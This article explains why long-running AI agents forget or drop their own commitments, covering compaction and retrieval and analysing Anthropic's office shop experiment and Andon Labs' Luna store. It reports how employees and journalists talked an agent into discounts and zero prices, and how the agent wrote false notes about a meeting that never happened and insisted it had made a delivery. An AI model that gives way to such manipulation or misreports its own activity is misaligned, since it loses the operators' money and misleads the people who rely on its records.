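# Why AI agents lose track of commitments and earlier decisions over weeks

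## What must an AI agent do to keep a commitment for weeks?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as email, payments, chat and files to act over many steps with little human direction. Engineers call the software, prompts and tools they build around the model scaffolding. Some agents now run for weeks. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm, had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month.

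Over such a stretch an agent tells people what it will do, settles questions and lays down rules. A commitment is a promise, decision or policy that the agent itself has made and that should govern its later actions. Orders that a user or an employer gives the agent fall outside this definition, although much of the research on long runs concerns such orders and bears on commitments only by analogy. A lapse is an occasion on which a commitment applied and the agent did not act on it, without having revised it openly. Lapses come in four kinds:

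- A promise left unkept: an agent assures a customer that it will order a spare part on Friday, and Friday passes without an order.
- A settled decision reopened: the agent in Anthropic's shop announced that it would do away with discount codes and was offering them again within days.
- A policy set and then forgotten: Luna, an agent that manages a San Francisco store for Andon Labs, wrote an attendance rule for the staff and then, as the blogger Goryachev reports, lost track of it for months.
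- A statement that contradicts an earlier one: an agent tells a customer in the first week that the shop takes returns, and in the third week that it never has.

One episode can fit two of these descriptions. The returning discount codes might also count as a forgotten policy, and someone who sees only the codes can't tell whether the model overrode an earlier decision it could see or no longer had access to that decision. The same uncertainty applies to all four kinds of lapse. It matters because better record-keeping would fix a failure to find a commitment but do little for a failure to keep to it.

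A revision is a deliberate, announced change to a commitment for a reason, and it does not count as a lapse. Suppose an agent promises delivery by Friday, learns on Wednesday that its supplier has gone bankrupt, and immediately writes to the customer with a new date. The agent has revised its commitment. If it had changed the date only in its own files, it would have lapsed, however good the reason, because the customer would still be relying on Friday. Moneywise reports that Luna explained to NBC in a phone interview why the store stocked a particular brand of tea, then minutes later sent an email saying "We do not sell tea." The second statement contradicts the first but openly withdraws it, so this also counts as a revision. The definition is harder to apply when a customer wears an agent down, because even if the agent announces the change openly, observers may disagree on whether the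 customer's persistence counts as a reason.

### Why the history does not fit

Apart from what it learned in training, a language model can use only the text that its scaffolding gives it at that moment, so it can draw on yesterday's conversation only if that text includes it. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text that a model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself, and likens it to working memory. Engineers measure its size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* borrows Anthropic's comparison of an agent's successive sessions to engineers working on a software project in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before.

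*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) covers four models from early 2026, one with a context window of 400,000 tokens and the others with windows of about a million. An agent fills this space quickly because its tool results, its own reasoning and users' messages all accumulate (He, 2026, *Context engineering*). When Salle and colleagues capped the usable history at 160,000 tokens, the two OpenAI models in their study reached the cap an average of 15 to 28 times per run, in runs of at most ten hours. That is roughly 2.4 to 4.5 million tokens per run, which is probably somewhat high because part of each new stretch is carried over from the last. At that pace, a million-token window would fill within hours.

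A shopkeeping agent has idle spells, so it fills its context window more slowly than an agent that writes software without a break, but it runs for far longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, over a history of many millions of tokens. Anthropic supplied note-keeping tools for the real shop because the full history would have overwhelmed the model's context window.

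Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives two reasons why longer context windows may not solve the problem. First, the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, relates every token in the window to every other, so *n* tokens produce *n*² pairs. Ten times as much text means a hundred times as many relations over which the model must spread its attention. Second, models see mostly shorter texts in training and have less practice with relations that span a very long one. The result is what researchers call context rot, a decline in how accurately a model recalls a given item as the text around it grows. Anthropic describes this decline as gradual. A promise from three weeks ago might therefore still be in a very large window but affect what the model does less than it would in a short text.

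### Compaction, notes and retrieval

The crudest way to keep working past the limit is to drop the oldest text. In most experiments in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the predecessor of the year-long test, the agent received only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. It lost any earlier promise it had not written down.

Most scaffolding for long runs now relies on compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary. When the history reaches a set length, the scaffolding pauses the agent and has a language model, usually the same one, summarise it. The agent then resumes with the summary in place of the history. Sources differ on when this happens. Salle and colleagues put the usual trigger at 90 to 95% of the context window. *Slipstream* (2026) describes systems that compact well before the window is full to stay ahead of context rot, and *Governance Decay* (2026)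 cites practitioners who compact at as little as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. An agent that compacts that early would go through many summaries over several weeks.

Each time a session is summarized, the agent can lose a commitment. Anything the summary omits no longer reaches the model in later steps of the session, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, and the agent can then make decisions inconsistent with the original conversation. Even a careful reading of the summary would not reveal the loss, because the compacted text alone does not show its errors, according to *Beyond Compaction* (2026).

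In one test by Salle and colleagues, agents had to rebuild a piece of software under three rules against cheating, which appeared only once, in the opening instructions. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The losses accumulate because the model writes each summary from the previous one, and nothing restores a lost rule. The team also examined 44 coding sessions with real users, from which a language model extracted 269 instructions. Summaries preserved 81% of them. They lost about 6% of the instructions on which features to build, but about 36% of those on how to work and about 37% of those on what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model keeps in its summary what it needs in order to continue, and an agent can continue without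 a prohibition. All of these instructions came from other people. But if an agent running a shop decides to issue no more discount codes, that decision looks much more like an instruction on what to leave alone than like a feature request, and there is no obvious reason why a summary would be more likely to preserve it because the agent made it.

The alternative is to keep records outside the window. Notes are anything the agent stores externally and must read back to use, such as a to-do list, a customer file or a staff handbook. Retrieval means bringing a stored record back into the window. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) compares this arrangement, which it traces to a system named MemGPT, to an ordinary computer. The window is like main memory, which is small and immediately usable, the external store is like the disk, and the model issues commands to move material between them.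 Some scaffolding combines the two methods. Anthropic has described clearing the window and starting a fresh agent with a structured handoff, a document that carries over the state of the work and the next steps.

Notes avoid the losses of summarising, but they make everything depend on retrieval. Retrieval requires choosing what to bring back at each step, and *Slipstream* calls this choice brittle when the stored fragments are noisy or similar. An agent may also never consult its notes. In the *Vending-Bench* runs, the best-performing model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote a long summary of each day to its scratchpad and never retrieved any of them, though Backlund and Petersson allow that writing them may have helped it reason. That model is now old, and later ones may not share the habit, but the case shows that a complete set of notes is not evidence that an agent uses them.

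### The steps between a promise and its performance

An agent that runs a furniture shop might tell a customer on 3 March that it will refund her deposit if her lamp has not arrived by 24 March. For her to get the money, several steps must all succeed.

The agent must first make a commitment specific enough to be kept or broken, unlike "I'll see what I can do." It must then record the commitment. For some hours or days, the message to the customer serves as the record because it is still in the context window. By 24 March, the agent has only a summary or a note to rely on, and a note that reads "customer waiting for lamp" omits what the agent promised. Next, the agent needs a cue, an event that prompts it to look up the commitment. This is difficult for a promise with a date because the relevant event is that the lamp doesn't arrive. Unless a calendar entry or a daily routine leads the agent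 to check, 24 March looks like any other day. Prohibitions are difficult for a different reason. If the agent has decided to give no more discounts, the cue is a customer asking for one, and her message won't mention that decision.

Once prompted, the agent must retrieve the record by searching in the right place and picking out the current version from among similar ones. It must then recognise that the commitment applies. If a lamp did arrive on 23 March but in the wrong colour, for example, the agent has to judge whether the promise covers that case, and it may treat the situation as a new one even with the exact words in its window. Finally, it must act on the commitment or openly revise it. Upholding means acting on a commitment that is in the window despite pressure to do otherwise, e.g. when the refund would leave the shop short of cash that week.

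An agent can often fail to keep a commitment even when each step is fairly reliable. It must record the commitment, receive a cue to recall it, retrieve it, recognize it and act on it. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed only about 77% of the time.

### A simple model

The steps sort themselves into two groups, according to whether the commitment has yet reached the window. Let *r* be the chance that the agent retrieves the record on a given occasion, which takes in the recording and the cue, and let *u* be the chance that the agent then upholds it, which takes in recognising that it applies. One more quantity is necessary, because an agent that has lost a commitment may do the right thing anyway. Let *c* be the chance that it does the same thing without the record. The chance of acting consistently on any one occasion is then

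*r*·*u* + (1 − *r*)·*c*

The first term covers cases where the agent gets the record back and holds to it, and the second covers cases where it decides afresh and happens to reach the same result. *c* depends on the commitment. A shopkeeping agent that once priced a drink sensibly will probably choose much the same price again without remembering the first decision, so *c* is high and hides the forgetting. On 24 March, an agent would have no reason to refund one particular deposit without the promise to go by, so *c* is close to zero for that commitment.

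Two hypothetical agents both have *c* = 0.6. Agent A retrieves the record half the time and always upholds it when it does. Agent B always retrieves the record and upholds it 80% of the time. The formula gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 for A and 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8 for B.

| | *r* | *u* | *c* | Consistent on one occasion | Consistent on 20 in a row | One occasion, record supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
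| Agent A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | about 1% | 1 |
| Agent B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | about 1% | 0.8 |

An agent with a score of 0.8 has a little over a 1% chance (0.8^20) of acting consistently on 20 occasions in a row. A busy shop could produce that many occasions in a few weeks. To have a 90% chance, the agent would need to act consistently about 99.5% of the time.

A and B behave alike, but the record-supplied test in the last column of the table can tell them apart. The experimenter places the commitment in the agent's context and sees whether the lapses stop. This sets *r* to 1, so the score equals *u*. A's lapses stop, so its problem was retrieval, while B still lapses one time in five with the commitment in its context. *Governance Decay* reports what happens when the record is removed instead. An agent that reliably refuses a prohibited action while the policy is in its context performs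 that action after compaction drops the policy. In the model's terms, that agent has a high *u* and a low *c*, and compaction has reduced its *r*.

A second run with the record withheld gives *c*. The retrieval rate is then *r* = (*s* − *c*)/(*u* − *c*), where *s* is the ordinary score. This gives 0.5 for A and 1 for B. The formula cannot be used if *u* and *c* are equal, because the record then makes no difference to what the agent does, so its behavior cannot show whether it retrieved the record.

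When an experimenter inserts the commitment just before the decision, the agent gets both the cue and the record, and the text sits where context rot harms it least. The resulting *u* may therefore be higher than it would be if the agent had found the same words deep in a long file. If the lapse disappears, the test also doesn't show which earlier step failed. Finding that out requires checking the agent's notes and tool-call log to see whether a record existed and whether the agent opened it.

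The model also depends on occasions being independent and *r* staying constant, and the figures from Salle and colleagues on successive summaries are evidence against both assumptions. A commitment dropped from one summary will usually be missing from the next. In an extreme case, agent A might keep the record throughout half its runs and lose it at the start of each of the others. Its average score would still be 0.8 per occasion, but its chance of 20 consistent occasions in a row would rise from about 1% to about 50%, and all the lapses would occur in the runs that lost the record.

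## Why did an AI shopkeeper bring back discounts it had decided to abolish?

In the spring of 2025, the agent that ran the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office decided to stop issuing discount codes after a customer questioned its discounts. It announced the decision, but within days it was issuing codes again. Anthropic's report mentions no announcement reversing the decision.

At least three things could have happened. The plan to abolish discounts may have dropped out of the model's context window, so the agent could no longer see it. The plan may have been in the window while the agent handed out discount codes anyway, because customers kept asking. Or the announcement may have been only an agreeable reply to the person who had raised the subject.

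### What the agent had to work with

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets stacked on top and an iPad for self-checkout. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*, the chart of its net worth runs from 13 March to 17 April 2025. Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius and says the model was Claude Sonnet 3.7. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, recalled it as the older Sonnet 3.5 on the podcast Latent Space a year later, but Anthropic is more likely to be right because it wrote its report within months of the experiment.

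In its instructions, the agent was the owner of a vending machine, its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic has published only an excerpt of these instructions, so outsiders don't know whether the rest covered discounts or when the agent should consult its notes.

The agent could search the web, change prices on the checkout system and talk to customers on Slack, the office's messaging service. It had an email tool for ordering stock and asking for help with restocking, but the tool could not send real email, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. It could also keep notes, and Anthropic gives the shop's balance and projected cash flow as examples of what it might record. It had no customer database, so to find out what it had offered a customer the week before, it had to rely on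 its notes or on whatever part of the history was still in its context window.

It is uncertain how much history that was. Axel Backlund, the other founder in the Latent Space interview, said that Andon Labs built the shop's software from almost exactly the code of its first simulated vending machine, replacing only the simulated parts. Petersson estimated that the work took about three days. The simulated agent could usually see only its most recent 30,000 tokens. If the shop's agent had the same limit, it could see only a short stretch of its own past, but neither founder said outright that the limit carried over.

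The software also suited a different kind of shop. Backlund and Petersson had expected the agent to choose snacks based on sales figures. Instead, employees ordered odd items one by one over Slack, and a single running agent had to switch between the conversations. Backlund gives the example of ten conversations at once, each with its own product to research and price to agree on.

### How the discounts came and went

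Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, and Anthropic reports that they immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. Many asked for discounts. In Anthropic's video about the project, transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, one employee recalls persuading the agent that he was the company's "preeminent legal influencer" and should have a discount code for his followers. The agent gave him a code for 10% off. When somebody bought an expensive item and mentioned the code, the agent rewarded the employee with a free cube of tungsten, a dense metal that had become a craze among the shop's customers. Other employees then claimed to be influencers or found other ways to ask for coupons.

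The agent also offered all Anthropic employees a 25% discount. One of them questioned this when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". If employees also accounted for 99% of sales and all claimed the discount, the shop would take in about $75 for every $100 of goods at list price. At the discounted price, it would lose money on anything marked up by less than a third over cost.

The agent's reply began "You make an excellent point!" and said that having so many employees among its customers brought both opportunities and challenges. After some further discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes. Within days, it was offering them again. Anthropic doesn't give exact dates or say how many requests, if any, the agent turned down in between, or what the customer who received the first new code had written.

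Besides issuing discount codes, the agent let many people use discounts it had given others to negotiate down prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some goods, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. These concessions cost money, but the steepest fall in the shop's net worth came from buying many metal cubes and selling them at a loss, often because the agent quoted prices without research.

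Anthropic's report describes one announced plan that the agent abandoned and one price increase, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit, and doesn't mention the agent undoing that increase. This supports a narrower claim than The Decoder's statement that the agent never stuck to pricing changes for long.

### Had the plan dropped out of view?

The set-up made it easy for the agent to lose track of its decision. If Slack messages, emails and search results came to 10,000 tokens a day, or roughly 7,500 English words, a 30,000-token context window would hold three days of them. An announcement made on Monday would be gone by Thursday unless the agent had written it down and read it back. The daily figure is a guess, and the real one could be several times higher, especially on days when the agent did a lot of web research.

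The agent was also handling several conversations at once, and a request for a coupon gave it no particular reason to search its notes for a plan to abolish coupons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closely related model, never read back its daily notes in the simulated business.

It is also possible that the plan was in the notes but the notes were wrong or confusing. An episode in the middle of the month shows how unreliable they could be. On 31 March the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist, and when a real employee pointed this out it threatened to find another supplier. The next morning it promised to deliver products to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When told that it had not turned up, it insisted that people had missed it, according to the video transcript in Learning Library. Its notes then recorded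 a meeting with Anthropic's security staff at which it learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic says that no such meeting took place, so reading the notes back would have given the agent a false account of its own week.

Forgetting can't fully explain the return of the discounts, however. An agent with no record of its plan still has to decide whether a particular customer should get a discount, and one intent on profit might refuse without any rule to go by. This agent granted discounts by default when customers asked, so in the simple model its *c*, the chance of acting consistently without the record, was low. Losing the plan would return it to that default. A model more focused on profit could have lost the plan just as completely, and no one would have noticed because it would have kept refusing discounts.

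### Did the agent see the plan and give way?

The reduced quotes are the best evidence that the agent could have brought back discounts with its decision to abolish them still in view. A customer who asks for a lower price than the agent has just quoted is usually doing so in the same conversation, so the quote was probably in the context window or in the customer's own message. The agent lowered the price anyway. This isn't quite the same as breaking an announced policy, because a quote leaves more room for bargaining than a rule does, and a customer who pays less than the quoted price can't complain of a broken promise. But it does show that the agent didn't always keep to an earlier decision it could see when a customer objected.

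Scaffolding normally sends a model its standing instructions with every request, so the agent very likely had the order to make a profit and the warning about bankruptcy in front of it each time it gave something away. But those instructions were general, and they came from Anthropic and Andon Labs rather than from the agent itself. The agent could have seen a discount as a way to win customers, whereas "no more discount codes" leaves little to interpret. It might still have followed a plainer rule, even though it gave away a tungsten cube while under orders to make money.

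The agent refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, even from the same employees who were talking it into giving them coupons. Those refusals probably rested on the model's training, which remains when a sliding window drops older text from the context. The plan to abolish discount codes existed only as text, so it could be dropped.

The shopkeeper could have returned to offering discounts while still refusing most requests for them. Suppose it always had its plan in its context and refused 95% of requests for a code, each independently of the others. By the fourteenth request, the chance that it had issued at least one code would be slightly better than even. In an office where people were competing to get money off, fourteen requests might take a day or two. Each code it issued also made the next one easier to get, because customers cited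 one another's discounts. Anthropic's phrase "return to offering them" could describe an agent that had abandoned its plan altogether or one that usually kept to it and slipped a few times, and the report gives no count that would show which.

### Was it only an agreeable reply?

The agent announced the plan to end discounts in a conversation with an employee who was arguing against them. One reading is that it was simply agreeing with the employee, as it agreed with the next customer by offering a discount, and that the contradiction appears only when the two conversations are compared. Petersson's description in the Latent Space interview fits this well. Andon Labs had tried to make the agent an entrepreneur who would stock an item if, say, five other people wanted it too, but "every time you asked for something, it just did it".

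Some of the agent's other responses look similar. When a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent said it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions, which is too vague to tell whether it followed through. Another customer pointed out that nobody would pay $3.00 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, but the agent did not change the price.

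But the agent did follow up some suggestions. After an employee proposed that it take pre-orders for specialised goods, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service, and special orders became the shop's main business. Every new request for an unusual item prompted the agent to keep providing the service, whether or not it had any record of having founded it, while every request for a coupon pushed it away from its plan to abolish discounts. The survival of the concierge service is therefore weak evidence that the agent could keep to a policy, and its return to discounts is weak evidence that it never adopted the plan to end them.

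The agent's actions right after the announcement would be better evidence of whether the plan ever took effect. If it disabled existing codes, wrote the new policy into its notes or refused even one customer a discount because of it, then the plan was in effect for a while. If it did none of these, the announcement affected only the conversation in which it appeared. It would still count as a commitment, because the agent told customers how the shop would treat them from then on, and they could reasonably expect it to follow through.

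### Anthropic's diagnosis

Anthropic presents the reversal as an example of the agent failing to learn reliably from its mistakes. It names possible causes in both the model's training and its setup, without choosing between them for this episode. It speculates that Claude gave in to customers too readily, including over discounts, because Anthropic had trained it to be helpful. It also says that learning and memory were substantial challenges in the first version of the experiment, that a customer database would probably have helped, and that many of the mistakes very likely came from inadequate scaffolding. Anthropic suggests firmer prompting and regular structured reflection on how the business is doing, and, in the longer term, training models with rewards for sound business decisions.

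Helpfulness and poor memory can act together. Training that inclines a model to say yes makes it less likely to uphold a rule in its context window, and less likely to refuse a discount when it has lost the rule. Poor memory determines how often the rule is lost. An agent with all of these weaknesses would lapse often, and fixing any one of them would help only in part.

Later improvements don't settle the question either. In the second phase of the project, Anthropic found that better prompts helped curb the unwise discounts. But better prompts would be expected to help whether the agent had been forgetting its policy or overriding it, because an instruction in the prompt is always in view and carries more authority than an old message to a customer. The discounts may also have decreased because Anthropic changed the model and the tools, and because its employees had begun to tire of asking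 for deals.

Anthropic has not released logs that would show why the agent resumed the discounts. An investigator would need the agent's notes from the days after the announcement and the full text the model received just before it issued the next discount code. If the plan was missing from that text, the agent had lost it. If the plan was there, the model's written reasoning might show whether the agent weighed it against the customer's request or ignored it. Some of this material evidently existed at the time, since Anthropic quotes the agent's messages and reports what its notes contained on 1 April.

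A later incident in the same shop shows that the order of messages doesn't always reveal why an agent acted. Backlund told Latent Space that a manager agent forbade the shopkeeping agent to buy an item, and the shopkeeping agent immediately announced that it had ordered it. The manager treated this as disobedience, but the shopkeeping agent had already started the checkout and didn't read the message until it was too late.

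Without logs, the next best option would be to test the same model with the announcement in its context window while customers ask for discount codes. If it still issued them, the agent might have yielded to pressure or never have treated the announcement as binding. Telling these explanations apart would take a further run in which a customer asks for a code once, politely, and doesn't argue. Anthropic's reports on the two phases describe no such test.

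### The Wall Street Journal newsroom

By late 2025 Anthropic's staff had largely stopped trying to trick the agent, so the company lent a machine to *The Wall Street Journal* to see how the agent would cope with hostile customers in a place Anthropic didn't control. Joanna Stern, the newspaper's technology columnist, led the trial, according to WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025). Anthropic says the reporters tested the set-ups from both phases. The first phase had used Sonnet 3.7, and the second Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5.

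The agent's task implied a basic pricing rule, to sell goods for more than they cost. Wilkins, in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, reports that about 70 journalists had access to the agent, and that after some 140 messages it declared a two-hour event during which everything in the machine was free, advertising "ALL vending machine items available at ZERO COST!" Someone then told it that charging for goods broke company policy, so it set its prices to zero. Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, reports that the shop lost more than $1,000 over the three-week trial.

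In Anthropic's office, the agent dropped a policy without saying so. In the newsroom, it announced the free event, gave it a time limit, and later abolished its prices for a stated reason, so both changes look more like revisions than lapses. But the reasons were weak. The agent accepted a customer's claim about company policy without checking it, even though every customer had an interest in the matter.

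Forgetting explains little of this. The agent had to change its existing prices to make everything free, and the claim about company policy would have been pointless if it had not been charging. Reporters who wanted free goods only needed a story the agent would accept, even if it had forgotten nothing. The 140 messages suggest that the first concession took sustained pressure, as one would expect from an agent that upholds its pricing most of the time but not indefinitely. A long exchange can also push older text out of a limited context window, so memory may have contributed as well.

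All of these results date from 2025 and come from models that Anthropic has since replaced. By June 2026 the office shop was running on the latest Sonnet model, and Backlund told Latent Space that the agent had become better at not setting prices too low. Petersson also saw newer models, trained with more reinforcement learning, becoming less inclined to do whatever a customer asked. These are impressions from people who run the shop every day, not measurements. They also concern the agent's judgement about prices, and an agent that prices sensibly on each request will seldom need to remember an earlier decision to do so.

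## Why did an AI store manager stop applying the staff handbook it wrote?

On 1 April 2026, Andon Labs, which built the vending shop in Anthropic's office, opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store with human employees and an AI manager called Luna. Luna wrote a staff handbook that included a rule about lateness. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna did not enforce the rule until Andon Labs told it to look for the handbook.

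Andon Labs described the case on 14 August in a post titled "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Press accounts of the post and the store's logs disagree about who had warned the employee and which of two models was running the store. Both points affect how far Luna's memory was to blame.

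### The store and its handbook

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave Luna $100,000, internet access and a corporate credit card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna also had a phone, an email account and access to the store's security cameras. It advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed about 20 people for 5 to 15 minutes each over Google Meet, with its camera off. The staff are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and legal protections, as Fortune (2026) reports.

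*On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, lists staff schedules, prices and stock orders among the decisions Luna mostly makes without human input. Luna takes broken tools and strategic doubts to "the Board", its human supervisors. Andon Labs also runs a guardrail system that compares Luna's behaviour with the standing instructions in its system prompt and alerts the lab when Luna breaks them. That system would not catch a breach of the handbook Luna wrote unless somebody had copied the handbook into the prompt.

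When Andon Labs asked Luna whether the store had basic employer rules, Luna had none and immediately wrote a full handbook, according to Andon Labs' posts on the social network X that appear in The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that under the attendance policy, an employee with three "unexcused" late arrivals in any 30 days could receive a formal written warning. Repeated lateness after a warning could lead to reduced hours or termination. TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarises an article in The Decoder, reports that Luna wrote the handbook six days before the hire, so the rule was probably in force for all 23 of the employee's shifts.

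Luna kept the handbook and went back to it at least once. Moneywise reports that Luna updated it after the cameras showed an employee on a smartphone during a slow period, so Luna could evidently find the document when it had a reason to look. This counts against the possibility that Luna wrote the handbook only to satisfy the person who asked, much as the vending agent may have announced the end of discounts to please a customer.

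### When the rule applied

The employee was punctual for only six of the 23 shifts, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. If the late arrivals were scattered at random, the third would on average fall on the fourth shift.

The rule also required three late arrivals within 30 days, and the press accounts do not date the individual shifts. The Indian Express, relaying a report in *Time* magazine, puts the dismissal in July, so the employment lasted at most 122 days, from 1 April to 31 July. In that time, an employee could be late at most ten times without being late three times within 30 days, by arriving late twice at the start of each 30-day stretch. An eleventh late arrival would have to complete a set of three. The employee was punctual for at most six shifts, so the eleventh late arrival came by the seventeenth shift.

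The employee therefore met the numerical condition between the third and seventeenth shifts. An early date is more likely, because someone working just over two shifts a week works nine shifts in 30 days. The employee then arrived late at least six more times, and perhaps as many as fourteen.

A rule that takes effect at the third late arrival depends on someone keeping count. According to TechFeed, Luna formally logged only six of the 17 late arrivals and said nothing about the other eleven. If the six entries were scattered at random among the 17, the third entry would on average have come with about the eighth late arrival. The gaps in the log might therefore have delayed a warning by about five late arrivals, but an agent that was checking its log against the handbook would probably still have counted three.

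### Did Luna excuse the late arrivals?

The rule counts only unexcused late arrivals, and Luna's replies were forgiving. Mint describes one exchange in which the employee said they would arrive at 10:45. Luna answered "no problem at all", asked them to get there safely, and said the store would simply open when they arrived, since the hour from 10 to 11 was always quiet. The employee clocked in at 11:08. If the store should have opened at 10:00, that was 68 minutes late, 23 more than Luna had agreed to. Mint also gives a figure of 68 minutes for a Sunday when the employee opened the store alone, so this was probably the same morning.

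Once Luna had the handbook in front of it, it treated the employee's punctuality as a matter for "our own progressive-discipline policy" and, in the passage Mint quotes, did not mention having excused anything. If each reply of this kind did excuse the late arrival, the rule never applied, and Luna was lenient but did not lapse. The wording Mint gives does not define "unexcused", and an employee whose manager answers "no problem" could reasonably think the matter closed. But if such replies excused lateness, no employee who sent a message first could ever receive a warning, which would leave little of the rule.

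A compromise would count the six logged late arrivals as unexcused and the other eleven as excused. Whether three unexcused arrivals fell within 30 days would then depend on the dates, since six spread over at least two months might never include three that close together. They were probably not that spread out, given how often the employee was late, but the public figures don't rule it out.

The handbook said that three late arrivals "could" lead to a warning, so a manager who considered a warning and decided against it would still have been following the policy. Two press accounts say that Luna had already given warnings, though the logs make this doubtful, and the other accounts don't describe it considering one before Andon Labs stepped in. Luna also didn't announce that it was relaxing the rule, so its leniency doesn't count as a revision.

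### What changed when Luna found the handbook

Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed action against the employee, and its proposal became more severe as the staff supplied more information.

| What Luna had to go on | What Luna did or proposed |
|---|---|
| A message that the employee would be late | A friendly reply and no warning |
| The handbook, after Andon Labs told it to search | A documented verbal warning |
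| The handbook, news of earlier formal conversations and a question about whether the employee was the right fit | Dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative |

The change between the first two rows is consistent with a retrieval failure, because Luna had recorded the rule, the record still existed, and Luna used it once it was back in the context window. Andon Labs favours this explanation. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* reports that the lab regards poor memory as one of the biggest causes of Luna's mistakes, with information sometimes falling out of its working context, and that Luna forgot to arrange staff for the store's opening. Luna lacked a cue to check the handbook, since a message from an employee who is running late needs a reply but doesn't mention the handbook.

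But the instruction to search for the handbook, given while an employee kept arriving late, also hinted that the supervisor wanted something done. Luna might have proposed some measure even if the search had found nothing. A better test would put the handbook in Luna's context without comment and then send Luna another message from a late employee. The press accounts don't describe such a test.

Luna's first proposal was also milder than the rule. Mint quotes Luna as proposing "a documented verbal warning", though some accounts, including those in The Indian Express and IBTimes UK, call it a formal warning. Under the handbook, the employee had long since been late often enough for a written warning. Luna's reason was that there was "no prior formal step on file". That is a good argument against dismissal, which the handbook reserves for lateness after a warning, but a poor one against a written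 warning, which needs only three late arrivals. Even with the rule's text in view, Luna leaned towards the gentler option, though it offered to go further if Andon Labs thought it was giving the problem too little weight.

### Who had warned the employee

Luna's file contained no formal step, yet Andon Labs then told Luna that several formal conversations had already taken place. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) attributes to Andon Labs the claim that Luna had issued repeated warnings. *Kom för sent till jobbet*, a Swedish account in Dagens PS, reports that Luna gave several warnings and offered extra training, but later says that Luna took no formal action for months.

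Luna very probably did not give the warnings, because according to the logs it had to learn of them from a member of the lab's staff. The conversations were also offline, according to The Indian Express and Profile's Russian article *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, which both relay *Time*. Luna works through messages, calls and cameras, so people must have held these conversations, most probably staff of Andon Labs. According to TechFeed, the lab reported in an earlier post that Luna and Mona, the agent that runs its Stockholm café, had approved all 26 leave requests and issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals.

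TechFeed adds that the earlier conversations included written warnings. If so, people at the lab had taken the step the handbook prescribed, but nobody had entered it in Luna's records, so Luna could not have found the warnings by searching. Forgetting explains why Luna did not start the disciplinary process itself, but the simpler explanation for its initial failure to recommend dismissal is that it didn't know about the warnings.

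The new information came with pressure to reconsider the employee. According to logs quoted by The Indian Express, the staff member mentioned the lateness, said that at least one thing seemed to go wrong on every shift, and added, "I want you to think about if this is really the right fit." Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs conceded to *Time* that this was a leading question. Luna reviewed the whole record, which also included private snacks on the company card and disregarded instructions, and recommended parting ways. Because Luna received the warnings and the question together, it is impossible to tell from the logs which of them changed its recommendation. The warnings alone would have been enough under the handbook, because the late arrivals that followed them counted as repeated lateness after a warning.

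Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) reports that Luna also advised holding a conversation for the dismissal, and that people carried out the dismissal. Andon Labs called the case "a single event and admittedly one where we had to remind her to act", as quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).

Before the employee left, Luna did connect a new event with an earlier decision without being told to look for it. When the employee wrote that they were stepping out to another store during a shift, Luna told them to come back at once, because nobody else was working that day. It then told the Board that the incident "reinforces the separation already greenlit". But that decision was recent, and an empty store with its door open is more alarming than a late start, so the episode is weak evidence of how Luna would treat a rule it had written months before.

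### The replay across seven models

Andon Labs replayed the dismissal scenario three times with each of seven models, then wrote on X that most models would have done the same as Luna, in a post reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. According to TechFeed, four models recommended dismissal in all three runs, and the more capable models did so more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, never recommended it, and Andon Labs did not explain why. If the other two models each recommended dismissal once or twice, it was recommended in 14 to 16 of the 21 runs.

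A user on X then guessed that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that critics had faulted for flattering its users, would not have fired anyone. Andon Labs tested this, and GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20% of its runs, so there must have been at least five.

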